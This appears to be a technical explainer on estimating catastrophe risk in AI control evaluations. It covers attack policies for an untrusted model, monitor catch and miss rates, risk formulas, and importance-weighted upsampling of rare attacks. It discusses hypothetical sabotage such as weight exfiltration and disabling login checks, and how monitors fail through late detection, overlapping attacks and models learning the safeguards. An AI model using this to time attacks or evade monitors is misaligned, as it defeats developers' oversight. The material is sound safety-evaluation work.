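# Upsampling rare attacks in AI control evaluations to estimate the risk of catastrophe

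## What a control evaluation estimates, and why waiting for attacks does not work

A control evaluation is a safety test for AI models that their developers do not fully trust. The testers replace the model with a version made to attack, leave the safeguards around it in place, and measure how often its attacks succeed. According to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported such tests in recent system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. The results are meant to help judge the risk over a whole deployment, but the attacks that matter most may be so rare that they are hard to count.

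Suppose a company gives an AI model a million tasks over several months, most of them routine programming and system administration. A few bad actions could cause an unacceptable outcome. For example, the model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine outside the company, or quietly remove a login protection that covers every employee. If the model works honestly almost all the time but attacks on about one task in 10,000, it will attack about 100 times over the whole deployment. A competent saboteur would attack rarely because every attempt risks discovery and some tasks offer much better opportunities than others.

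### The parts of the test

The model in this example is an untrusted model, meaning one whose developer cannot rule out that it would deliberately cause harm. The red team designs the attacks for the evaluation. An attack is one attempt, during one task, to cause the harmful outcome. The red team also writes an attack policy, the rule that determines which tasks the simulated model attacks on, how often and how. The attack rate is the share of all deployment tasks on which the model attacks, 0.01% in the example. Griffin and colleagues use "attack policy" more narrowly, for the procedure that turns a given task into an attack. The wider sense is more useful for estimating risk over a deployment because it includes the choice of tasks, which makes the attacks rare.

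Test cases usually pair a main task, an ordinary request from a user, with a side task that represents the harm. In one setting Griffin and colleagues used, the main tasks involve configuring cloud servers, and one side task is to disable the rule that makes staff confirm their logins with a hardware key. The simulated model has to do both tasks without attracting attention.

A monitor is a model or other classifier that scores the untrusted model's work for signs of an attack. Work that scores above a threshold goes to an audit, a closer and much more expensive review, often by a person. The developer can audit only a small share of honest work, and this share, the audit budget, determines the threshold. With a budget of 0.5%, the developer runs the monitor over a large body of honest work and sets the threshold at the score that only the most suspicious 0.5% exceeds. A million honest tasks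 would then produce about 5,000 audits. The monitor's miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of attack transcripts (full records of an attempt) that it fails to flag.

An attack may cause the harm before anyone catches it, with probability s, the undetected success rate. The safeguards may instead detect it in time to stop the harm and end the deployment, with probability c, the catch rate. Any other attack is a silent failure, which does no damage and goes unnoticed, so the model can try again. Silent failures can be common because sabotage is often difficult in itself. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) ran attacks in LinuxArena, a test setting built from software systems, and the simulated model completed its side task only 25.5% of the time.

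### A probability that takes the attack as given

Evaluators want to know the catastrophe risk, which is the probability that an attack succeeds before any attack is caught, given that the model attacks at all. A short formula gives this risk in terms of s and c. Because the definition assumes that the model attacks, the risk doesn't measure how likely the model is to attack, which readers of safety reports can easily overlook.

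Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give a decomposition that shows where the condition sits. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They write the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome as a product:

P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

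A control evaluation helps estimate only the last factor. Suppose a developer estimates the product of the first two factors at 20%, and the evaluation gives a catastrophe risk of 10%. The overall risk is then 2%. If later research on the model's motives lowers the 20% to 1%, the overall risk falls to 0.1%, while the evaluation's figure stays at 10%. Balesni and colleagues expect current methods to produce badly calibrated numbers, and they recommend multiplying the factors mainly as a way to organise the reasoning.

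Assuming that the model is hostile also makes the evaluation useful, because nobody yet has a dependable way to show that a capable model has no hidden aims. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too young to be the main basis of a safety argument. If a developer can show that the risk of catastrophe is low under this assumption, the safety argument holds even if the developer is wrong about the model's motives. However, the red team has to supply the hostile behaviour, and the estimate holds only for attacks like the ones it supplies.

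The estimate assumes that the model attacks, at a rate that the attack policy fixes in advance. The evaluation leaves open whether the model would ever attack.

Griffin and colleagues prefer to leave out motives. They aim to estimate the probability that, if the company deployed the agent, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. This includes harm the agent causes through confusion as well as harm it intends. The probability is conditional on a dangerous action occurring, so it doesn't measure how likely such an action is.

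### What plain observation would yield

Running the untrusted model on a sample of ordinary work would produce too few attacks to study. If the model attacks in one of every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 400 tasks would contain 0.04 attacks on average. About 96 of every 100 such trials would contain no attacks, and their results would look the same as those of a model that never attacks. To collect 400 attacks, the company would need about four million tasks, four times as many as in the deployment whose safety it wanted to establish beforehand.

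OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal coding agents illustrates a second difficulty, which comes with larger trials. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of working sessions in its first five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from internal red-teaming.

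Twenty million sessions with an attack rate of one in 10,000 would contain 2,000 attacks, so the absence of top-level alerts is some evidence against frequent and clumsy sabotage. It cannot establish much more, because the log would look the same whether there were no attacks or the monitor missed them all. OpenAI had one outside check, which was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately through internal channels. But interactions that employees notice unaided are probably among the easier ones to catch. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing independently which sessions contained an attack, and nobody has that information for live work.

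Two lines of research try to learn more from the model's own behaviour. One of them, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), addresses the same problem, that a small test can miss behaviour that appears among billions of requests. It estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows regularly with the number of queries, and the paper successfully extrapolates this trend to as many as a thousand times more queries. The method suits behaviours that the model already shows with some measurable probability under test. It is less reassuring for a model that holds back, because good behaviour in testing puts no firm limit on how often the model attacks later.

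The other approach is to build a sampler that produces the model's rare misbehaviour on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such samplers, found that no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline. The baseline draws transcripts from the model, keeps the few that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes the original model on those. If the behaviour appears in one in 10,000 transcripts, the baseline needs about 10,000 draws for each transcript it keeps, so the best of the established training methods still begins by waiting for the rare event.

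Control evaluators avoid the wait by making the attacks themselves. They cannot do this in the real deployment because, as Olmo and colleagues point out, an attack on live infrastructure could cause the harm the evaluation is supposed to measure. So they need a proxy environment, a safe test setting where the simulated model can attempt a harmless stand-in for the catastrophe and the evaluators can score the result. For example, to study the theft of model weights, evaluators can disconnect a copy of the network from the outside world and check whether a large dummy file reaches another machine. The evaluators define success in advance, so they have the independent record of what happened that live monitoring lacks.

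### The comparison with nuclear plants

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris proposed this way of estimating the danger of rare attacks in their 2024 notes on control evaluations for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and two co-authors had already set out the basic method in a paper on AI control, and Griffin and colleagues call evaluations that follow this method "control-style". The notes addressed the harder problem of a real deployment, using the running example of a six-month project with 200 million potentially dangerous tasks and enough staff to audit one million of them. The evaluators could spend only about a tenth of what the deployment would cost, so they could not afford to run the full scenario even once.

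Greenblatt and Shlegeris used nuclear security as a precedent. To test whether guards can stop an attack on a reactor, a red team carries out modified versions of parts of an attack, using as much of the real infrastructure as it safely can, instead of launching a real assault on a working reactor. Analysts then use the results to judge the risk. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed dividing the work in the same way for AI. Evaluators would measure a few quantities in proxy environments, such as how often attacks succeed and how often the safeguards catch them, and would feed the measurements into a mathematical model of the whole deployment.

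The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its version a force-on-force inspection. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes two phases. Specialists first work through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the plant. A mock adversary force then carries out several commando-style raids on the real site, using simulated weapons and explosives, and tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. The plant's normal guards stay on duty throughout, while a second guard force takes part in the exercise. The attackers work from a "design basis threat", an official description of the adversary. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, each plant must be able to defend against this threat, and the mock attackers must be separate from the plant's own security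 staff.

Like catastrophe risk, the results of these exercises are conditional on an attack taking place. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested (47%) failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal. That figure was alarming, but it didn't measure how likely a terrorist attack was. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the more recent failure rate at about 5 to 10% of plants a year. He also objects to an April 2026 decision that, by 2028, will have plants conduct the exercises themselves while the NRC only observes. He argues that a plant that stages its own attack has many chances to tilt the exercise in the defenders' favour. An AI developer that runs its own red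 team is open to the same suspicion.

This precedent only partly supports the AI proposal. The NRC says the exercises are meant to find deficiencies so that the plant can correct them. A few raids at each site can do that well, but they cannot establish a small probability. Evaluators also cannot simply borrow the more quantitative methods that engineers use for nuclear accidents. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), a Sandia National Laboratories report, warns that methods which work for safety "do not automatically do a good job in security". Engineers can often estimate how frequently a pump fails from past failures, but an attacker chooses when to strike, and may choose a moment because the defences are weak then.

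### Two kinds of rarity

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested upsampling for attacks that occur only rarely. The red team knows which tasks its attack policy would target, so the evaluators can sample those tasks far more often than they occur in the deployment and then reweight the results to match the deployment's mix of tasks. They use this knowledge only for the estimate and never give it to the monitor. Upsampling addresses the rarity of attacks among tasks, but not the possible rarity of undetected successes among attacks. Discussions of "rare failures" can easily confuse the two.

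Griffin and colleagues' results show how rare undetected successes can be. They tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production, and counted only transcripts in which the simulated model completed its side task. With the two basic sets of attack instructions, the monitor missed 0.2% and 0.5% of these transcripts in the cloud-configuration setting, and none in LinuxArena. The table below applies the 0.5% rate to the example deployment. For simplicity, it assumes that every attack would do the harm if the monitor missed it, and that each trial continues after an attack is caught.

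| Tasks run | Attacks expected | Undetected successes expected |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ordinary tasks | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million ordinary tasks (the whole deployment) | 100 | 0.5 |
| 4 million ordinary tasks | 400 | 2 |
| 400 attacked tasks | 400 | 2 |

Upsampling cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 10,000, from four million to 400. Those 400 tasks still produce only two undetected successes, so the resulting risk estimate is unreliable. Running more attacked tasks would help, but each additional success takes about 200 attacks.

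Stronger attacks have a much larger effect. When Griffin and colleagues had another model repeatedly rewrite the attack transcripts using feedback from substitute monitors, the miss rate in the cloud-configuration setting reached 23.0%. At that rate, 400 attacks would yield 92 undetected successes, plenty for a stable estimate. Successes were therefore scarce in the basic test partly because of which attacks the red team had tried, and no reweighting of tasks could have revealed this.

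## From one attack to the chance of catastrophe before a catch

The rates s and c describe how a single attack ends, but a deployment gives the model many chances to attack and the safeguards many chances to catch it.

Suppose a hypothetical evaluation finds an undetected success rate s of 0.05 and a catch rate c of 0.45. Of every 100 attacks, 5 cause the harm, the safeguards catch 45 in time, and the other 50 fail without being caught.

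A model that attacks on one task in 10,000 would make about 100 attacks in a million tasks. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reject a calculation of this kind in *Safety Cases*, partly because developers who see a failed attempt will react to it. They analyse a deliberately extreme reaction, in which a single clear and competent attempt leads the developer to withdraw all its AI systems until reviewers approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attack succeeds before the safeguards catch one. In the example, the safeguards catch nine attacks for every one that succeeds, so the developer will almost certainly have shut the model down, or suffered the catastrophe, long before the hundredth attack.

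### Adding up the chances

Let p be the attack rate and N the number of tasks in the deployment. On any one task, three things can happen to the deployment as a whole:

- With probability ps, the model attacks and succeeds, which is the catastrophe.
- With probability pc, the model attacks and the safeguards catch it, which ends the deployment safely.
- With probability 1 − p(s + c), the deployment goes on, because the model either worked honestly or attacked and failed silently.

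For the catastrophe to happen on task number k, the deployment must first survive the k − 1 tasks before it. The probability of this is:

(1 − p(s + c))^(k − 1) × ps

Adding up these probabilities for every task from the first to the last gives a geometric series, with the sum:

Risk = s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − p(s + c))^N]

An attack is decisive here if it ends in either an undetected success or a catch. The bracketed term is then the probability that at least one decisive attack occurs within N tasks, and s/(s + c) is the probability that a decisive attack succeeds undetected.

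In the example, each task has a 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 probability of a decisive attack. A decisive attack is practically certain over a million tasks, so the bracket equals 1 and the risk is 0.05/0.50 = 10%. The attack rate no longer affects the risk. Clymer and colleagues give the same ratio for independent attempts.

The dice game craps has the same structure. A player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling until the dice show another 4, which wins, or a 7, which loses. Two dice can make a 4 in three ways and a 7 in six, so the player wins with probability 3/9, or one third. Every other roll only delays the outcome, as do honest tasks and silent failures in a long deployment.

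As a result, a safeguard can make each attack less likely to succeed without lowering the risk over a long deployment. Suppose a new safeguard turns half of all successes and half of all catches into silent failures, so that s falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and c from 0.45 to 0.225. Each attack is now half as likely to cause the harm, but the risk over a long deployment is still 10%, because the model tries again after each silent failure. Halving s while c stays at 0.45 would lower the risk to 5.3%, and so would doubling c to 0.90 while s stays at 0.05.

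### How long the deployment has to be

The attack rate does matter when the deployment is too short for a decisive attack to be nearly certain. The table keeps the attack rate at one in 10,000 and varies the number of tasks. The second column shows how many attacks the model would make on average if nothing stopped it.

| Tasks | Attacks expected | Catastrophe | Catch | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
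| 10,000 | 1 | 3.9% | 35.4% | 60.7% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 9.2% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9.9% | 89.4% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

The expected number of decisive attacks if nothing stopped the model, Np(s + c), determines how close the risk comes to its limit. When this number reaches 3, which takes about 60,000 tasks in the example, the risk is at 95% of the limit. A model that attacked a tenth as often, on one task in 100,000, would still bring a risk of 9.9% over a million tasks. Evaluators cannot observe the attack rate, but for a long deployment they need only assume that the model would attack often enough to bring the risk near its limit.

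The 3.9% in the first row includes runs in which the model never attacks. A model with this attack rate has a 37% chance of making no attack in 10,000 tasks, and the formula counts those runs as safe. Among runs with at least one attack, the risk is 6.2%. Either figure could be called the risk "given that the model attacks", but the formula calculates the first, which assumes only that the model follows the attack policy, not that an attack occurs.

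An attack policy may instead fix the number of attacks. For k attacks the risk is:

s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s − c)^k]

With exactly one attack, this reduces to s, or 5% in the example. The risk rises to 7.5% with two attacks and 8.75% with three, entirely because the model can try again after a silent failure. If s were 0.005 and c were 0.045, so that 95% of attacks failed silently, the risk would be only 0.5% for one attack but still 10% over a long deployment. A low success rate per attack is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the catch rate is much higher than the success rate.

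### When one catch is not enough

The derivation assumes that the first catch ends the deployment. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that a scheming model is much less likely to succeed once its developer has caught it trying to escape, for instance by copying its weights elsewhere, because the developer then knows that it is working against the safeguards. But Redwood's later *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* questions whether the developer would then stop using the model. It points out that Redwood's original method for control evaluations implies a developer who is quite willing to withdraw a model once confident that it is scheming, and calls this rather unlikely. A company might depend on the model by then, or might explain away the first incident as a malfunction.

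Suppose, then, that the developer withdraws the model only after m catches. Silent failures still drop out in a long deployment, so only the decisive attacks count. The outcome is safe only if the first m decisive attacks are all catches. Each is a catch with probability c/(s + c), which gives:

Risk = 1 − (c/(s + c))^m

With the example's values, a developer who needs three catches faces a 27.1% risk of catastrophe (1 − 0.9^3), compared with 10% for a developer who needs only one.

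Buck Shlegeris has suggested a shortcut for this case, which keeps the original ratio but divides c by the number of catches needed and counts the remaining catches as silent failures. For three catches, c becomes 0.15 and the risk is 0.05/0.20 = 25%, which is close to the exact answer. The gap is much wider for 30 catches, the number in Shlegeris's own illustration.

| Catches needed | Exact risk | Shortcut |
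|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 52.6% |
| 30 | 95.8% | 76.9% |

The shortcut gives a lower figure because it assumes the developer shuts the model down with probability 1/30 after each catch, instead of always waiting for the thirtieth. Such a developer still waits for 30 catches on average, but sometimes acts after the first or second, before the model has had many chances to cause a catastrophe.

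With two or more catches, the shortcut always understates the risk. The exact probability of a safe outcome is 1/(1 + s/c)^m, while the shortcut gives 1/(1 + m × s/c), which is too high because its denominator is smaller. The error is small when the risk is small. If s were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the exact risk with 30 catches would be 3.28% and the shortcut would give 3.23%. When the risk is high enough to worry about, the exact formula is just as easy to use.

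Both calculations assume that the developer learns nothing from the early catches. Clymer and colleagues expect more complicated reactions in practice, such as withdrawing some of the systems or using more computing power for monitoring. The exact formula can include these reactions if each stage has its own values of s and c. Suppose the developer tightens the safeguards after the first catch, so that s falls to 0.01 and c rises to 0.60. The probability of three catches in a row is then 0.900 × 0.984 × 0.984 = 87.1%, so the risk is 12.9% instead of 27.1%. To claim the lower figure, the evaluators would have to test both the original and the tightened safeguards, the latter against attacks by a model that might know about the change.

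If the developer ignored every catch, the risk of catastrophe over 10,000 tasks would rise only from 3.9% to 4.9%, because the model would seldom attack more than once or twice. Over a million tasks, the risk would rise from 10% to 99.3%, so nearly all the safety of the long deployment comes from the developer's willingness to stop after a catch.

### Detection that comes too late

Olmo and colleagues use the same ratio from the other side, as the probability that the monitor detects an attack before an undetected success. They call this "safety", and estimate it as:

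P(detected) / [P(detected) + P(undetected and successful)]

If every detection counts as a catch, safety is one minus the catastrophe risk of a long deployment, so the running values give 90%. Safety is always measured at a particular audit budget, because without a limit on audits a monitor could reach perfect safety by flagging everything. A larger budget lowers the threshold for an audit, which can turn undetected successes and silent failures into detections.

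This measure counts detected attacks even if they fail at their side task, which makes sense because a botched attempt can still reveal that the model is hostile. But it assumes that reviewers recognise a botched attempt as an attack. Suppose that, of the 45 attacks in every 100 that the monitor flags, 30 fail at the side task and 15 complete it. If reviewers dismissed half of the 30 failures as honest mistakes, the true catch rate would be 0.30 and the risk would rise to 0.05/0.35 = 14.3%.

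The 15 attacks that complete the side task raise a more serious problem, because the monitors in this work score an attack's whole transcript and so can flag an attack after it has succeeded. The safety ratio counts such an attack as detected rather than successful, which is right only if the developer can still stop the harm. A reviewer who notices after an hour that the model has removed a login protection may be able to restore it before anyone takes advantage, but if the model has sent its own weights to an outside machine, shutting down the deployment won't get them back.

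Since c counts only attacks caught in time, those that the monitor flags too late belong in s, even though someone eventually notices them. Moving them from c to s leaves the sum s + c unchanged, so if late detections make up a share d of all attacks, the corrected risk is:

(s + d)/(s + c)

Here s and c are the values before the correction. In the example, each percentage point of late detections adds two percentage points to the risk. If all 15 completed attacks did irreversible harm before the review, the risk would be 0.20/0.50 = 40%, four times the original figure, even though the monitor flagged the same transcripts.

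Whether a detection comes in time depends on the speed of the response as well as the speed of the monitor. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats this as a race. The defenders prevent the harm if the time to detect the attack, plus the time from detection to an effective response, is shorter than the time the attack needs to do damage. In a simple version of the model, harm occurs at a constant rate α per hour, detection occurs at a constant rate γ, and the response takes a fixed time m (no longer the number of catches). The probability of prevention is then:

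γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm)

The first factor has the same form as c/(s + c) because it is also the probability that one event happens before another. The second is the reduction due to a slow response. Suppose an attack takes 24 hours on average to cause harm and the monitor takes 2 hours on average to detect it. An immediate response prevents the harm in 92.3% of cases, a 4-hour response in 78.1%, and a 12-hour response in 56.0%. Faster monitoring cannot fully offset a slow response. If the response takes 12 hours, even instant detection would prevent the harm in no more than 60.7% of cases.

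With 15 completed attacks in every 100, the risk of catastrophe is 16.6% for the 4-hour response and 23.2% for the 12-hour response. These figures assume that the time to harm is independent of the times for detection and response. That assumption fails if a saboteur starts an attack when reviewers are away or picks a form of harm that takes seconds. For such cases, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* replaces the simple formula with one that uses the probability that the attack is still unfinished, given how long detection and response took. An evaluation can supply the data for this formula only if it records when the harm in each attack became irreversible, as well as whether the monitor flagged the transcript.

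### Attacks that overlap or change

The risk formula also assumes that each attack is resolved before the next begins. Review delays can break this assumption even if every catch comes in time. Suppose the million tasks take 100 days, so that the model attacks about once a day. When the monitor flags an attack, reviewers hold back the work, which prevents the harm, but they need three days to confirm what happened. Meanwhile, the model continues with other tasks and makes three more attacks.

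The chance that at least one of those three succeeds is 1 − 0.95^3 = 14.3%. The developer therefore faces the original 10% risk, plus a 14.3% risk in the 90% of cases where the first decisive attack was caught, for a total of 22.8%. Suspending the model at every alert would bring the risk back to 10%, but with an audit budget of 0.5%, about 50 honest tasks a day would trigger a suspension. Even if reviewers worked quickly, many copies of the model attacking at the same time would cause the same difficulty.

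Finally, the formula assumes that s and c stay the same from one attack to the next. If the success and catch probabilities are drawn afresh for each attack, their averages still give the right answer, but a weakness that persists across many attacks does not average out. The rates may also change because the model learns. Clymer and colleagues note that a model whose attack goes unnoticed may gain knowledge of the safeguards and so do better on its next attempt.

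Suppose the first attack has the usual values, but after one silent failure s doubles to 0.10 and c falls to 0.40. The first attack succeeds 5% of the time. It fails silently half the time, and the model then has a 0.10/0.50 = 20% chance of eventually succeeding before it is caught. The overall risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 15%, compared with the 10% that the formula gives with the initial values.

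To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues propose giving the simulated model a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. In this example, one practice attempt would reveal the higher rates, and the evaluators would report a risk of 20%. That is more than the true 15%, because the practice attempt gives the model knowledge that in a real deployment it could gain only by risking being caught.

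## Sampling the attacked tasks more often and weighting the results back

The risk formula uses the average values of s and c over the attacks a model would make in deployment. Evaluators estimate both by running a few hundred attacked tasks in a proxy environment. The test's mix of tasks differs from the deployment's, so they weight each result to make the averages reflect the deployment's mix.

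### From an attack policy to a labelled run

The red team first states its attack policy precisely enough for an outsider to tell, for any task, whether the simulated model would attack. "Attack on every task that changes the firewall or login settings of a production server" is precise enough because an outsider can apply it by reading the task description, whereas "attack when a good opportunity comes up" is too vague.

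The evaluators then need tasks that fit the policy. They can find them with a red-team input classifier, a program or small model that applies the policy's rule to each task description. If a task fits the rule, the simulated model attacks. Otherwise, the original untrusted model does the task normally. The classifier saves money because classifying a task description costs far less than carrying out the task. To find 400 attacked tasks, the classifier must still process about four million descriptions, but the model carries out only those 400.

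The simulated model attacks exactly the tasks that the classifier selects, so the classifier cannot be wrong about which tasks the model attacks. If the model chose when to attack, a separate classifier could only predict its choices, and the evaluators would never sample the attacks that the classifier missed. Setting the policy with a classifier also reduces the number of runs needed to compare policies, because each policy needs its own set of attacked runs but the evaluators can use one large set of honest runs for all of them.

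Evaluators may run out of real tasks of the right kind. Suppose 100 tasks in every million fit the rule, of which 75 change firewall settings (type A) and 25 change login settings (type B). To find 200 type B tasks, the evaluators would have to search eight million task descriptions. If the company has records of only a million, they can run each of the 25 type B tasks eight times, although repeated runs reveal less than new tasks. Or they can fine-tune a configurable task generator, usually a language model that writes realistic tasks, to write only type B tasks. Generated tasks may be easier or harder to attack than real ones, so the evaluators need to compare the two before relying on the results.

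After each run, the evaluators label the attack as caught, an undetected success or a silent failure, using information that the monitor lacks. For example, they can place a secret string of no value on a protected machine and record a success if the string turns up outside it. This check can be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the monitor's judgement.

The evaluators reset the environment after each run and continue even after an attack is caught, although that would end a real deployment. They do this because they are measuring each attack separately. The risk formula later accounts for the order in which successes and catches might occur.

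### The importance weights

Let p(x) be the probability that a task drawn from the deployment is task x, and q(x) the probability that the evaluators draw x in the test. (The attack rate, written as p alone in the risk formula, is the sum of p(x) over all the tasks that the model attacks.) Let f(x) be the result that the evaluators want to average, for instance 1 if the model attacks on task x and succeeds undetected, and 0 otherwise. Then:

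E_p[f(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) f(x)]

The left side is the average over the deployment, and the right side is the average over the test with each result multiplied by its importance weight, p(x)/q(x). The two are equal because each task contributes q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) to the right side. The q(x) cancels and leaves p(x) × f(x), the task's contribution to the deployment average. For example, if the evaluators draw a task a thousand times as often as it occurs in deployment, each result on it gets a weight of 1/1000.

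The cancellation fails if q(x) is zero, so every task that the model would attack in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test. Statisticians call this the support condition. Tasks that the model would do honestly don't need to appear among the attack runs, because f(x) is zero for them.

Statisticians call the whole method importance sampling, and it is also used outside control evaluations. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested it for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) on random inputs. The tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Two versions of importance sampling gave better estimates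 than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.

ARC had to search for inputs that made the rare token likely, and engineers who test physical systems face a similar search. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes using a statistical model to learn where behaviour changes from safe to unsafe, and choosing new tests accordingly. Control evaluators can skip the search for attacks, because the red team has decided where they occur, but they don't know in advance which attacks will succeed. ARC points out that importance sampling gives no positive estimate if nobody can find an input that produces the event. Evaluators have the same problem if none of their 400 attacks succeeds.

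### A worked example

Of the attacked tasks in deployment, 75% are type A and 25% are type B. The evaluators run 200 attacks on each type, so each makes up 50% of the attacks in the test. A type's weight is its share of attacks in deployment divided by its share in the test, which is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 for type A and 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for type B.

| | Type A | Type B | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
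|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Undetected successes | 4 | 28 | 32 | 20 |
| Catches | 108 | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Silent failures | 88 | 136 | 224 | 200 |

With the weights, s = 20/400 = 0.05 and c = 180/400 = 0.45, so the risk over a long deployment is 0.05/0.50 = 10%. The unweighted totals give 32/(32 + 144) = 18.2%, which would be correct if half of the model's attacks were on login settings, where the safeguards are weak. The 75/25 split comes from the red team's attack policy, and a real model might split its attacks differently.

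The evaluators could have avoided weights by running 300 attacks on type A and 100 on type B, but they would then have expected only 6 + 14 = 20 undetected successes. Instead, they gave half the runs to type B, observed 32, and learned more about the type of attack that is more likely to succeed. The extra successes help reduce the estimate's variance, although the unequal weights offset some of that reduction.

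It is simpler to take the weighted averages of s and c first and then calculate the risk once, which gives 10%. Calculating the risk separately for each type gives 4/112 = 3.6% for type A and 28/64 = 43.8% for type B, and weighting these by 75% and 25% gives 13.6%, which is too high. Those weights are wrong because a deployment ends with the first decisive attack, and attacks of type A are decisive more often (56% of the time, compared with 32%). Type A therefore accounts for 84% of decisive attacks, and weighting the separate risks by 84% and 16% also gives 10%.

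For a long deployment, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the estimated risk. The weights of 1.5 and 0.5 come from measuring p(x) among attacked tasks only. If the evaluators measured p(x) among all tasks in the deployment, both weights would be 10,000 times smaller. The weighted averages would then be probabilities per task rather than per attack, 0.000005 for success and 0.000045 for a catch. Their ratio would be the same, so the estimated risk would still be 10%. The evaluators therefore need to know how the attacks divide between the types, but not the attack rate.

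### How the weights can go wrong

Suppose the company had no safe copy of its login system, so the evaluators tested only type A. They would report a risk of 3.6% instead of 10%, and more runs would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. They could detect the gap by checking whether the weights average 1 over all the runs, as they do in the example. If type A makes up 75% of attacked tasks in deployment and 100% in the test, every run has a weight of 0.75, meaning a quarter of the attacks are missing from the test. But the check fails if the evaluators don't know that type B exists, because they would then take type A to be 100% of the attacks, and the weights would average exactly 1.

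An attack policy may also involve chance. Suppose a million tasks included 750 firewall tasks, and the model attacked a random tenth of them along with all 25 login tasks. It would still make 75 attacks of type A and 25 of type B. The evaluators would make the simulated model attack on every firewall task they drew, because otherwise nine in ten of those runs would contain no attack. They would then multiply the weight of each firewall run by one tenth. If they forgot this step, they would treat type A as 97% of the attacks and report a risk of 4.3%.

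The example also uses the same weight for every task within a type, which is correct only if the evaluators choose tasks at random within each type. The engineers who build the test might prefer login tasks with short descriptions and few dependencies, because these are easier to reproduce. If such tasks also give an attacker fewer places to hide a change, the true success rate for type B could be well above 14%. A weight of 0.5 corrects for the number of type B tasks in the test, but not for which ones the engineers picked. The evaluators could divide type B into simple and complicated tasks with separate weights if they tested some of each.

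### Using the red team's secret

Unlike anyone defending a real deployment, the evaluators know which tasks the model will attack. They can use this knowledge because it changes only how often each task appears in the test, and the weights undo that change. The monitor still receives each transcript as it would in deployment and scores it without being given the attack policy.

The estimate would be worthless if the monitor had access to the red team's policy for choosing which tasks to attack. In the example with 100 attacks, only 100 tasks in a million involve firewall or login settings, so the monitor could flag all of them with only 2% of the 5,000 audits, and the catch rate would be close to 100%. In a real deployment, the developer would not have the policy, and the model could attack on some other kind of task.

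Parts of the secret can also leak by accident. The developer might improve the monitor with transcripts from an earlier round of the same evaluation and then test it against the same policy. Or the evaluators might take all their honest tasks from company records and all their attacked tasks from a generator. A monitor trained on such data could learn to give high scores to tasks in the generator's writing style, even though no attack in deployment would have that style. To check for this, the evaluators can have the original untrusted model work honestly on some of the generated tasks. If the monitor flags this work much more often than honest work on similar real tasks, it is probably reacting to the source of the task.

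### Thresholds and queues

The identity has the same f(x) on both sides, so the weights correct only for how often a task appears in the test, not for changes in what happens once it appears. If the safeguards work better or worse because attacks are common, the test measures different values of s and c, and no choice of weights will recover the right ones.

The audit threshold is the easiest place to make this mistake. Suppose the evaluators ran the monitor on 400 attacks and 400 honest transcripts and audited the 0.5% with the highest scores. They would audit only four transcripts and could catch at most 1% of the attacks. In the deployment, the same budget allows about 5,000 audits, and the 100 attacks would use only 2% of those audits even if they all exceeded the threshold. The evaluators should therefore set the threshold as a fixed score, using honest transcripts alone, and count every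 attack that exceeds it, however many there are.

The honest tasks must also come in the same proportions as in deployment. Suppose 20,000 of the million honest tasks are system administration, which looks more like sabotage than ordinary programming. At the correct threshold, the monitor flags 2,000 of these and 3,000 of the other 980,000, for a total of 5,000, or 0.5%. If the evaluators set the threshold using system administration alone, they would raise it until the monitor flagged only 0.5% of those tasks, or 100. The monitor would then miss attacks in the evaluation that it would catch in deployment, and the estimated risk would be too high.

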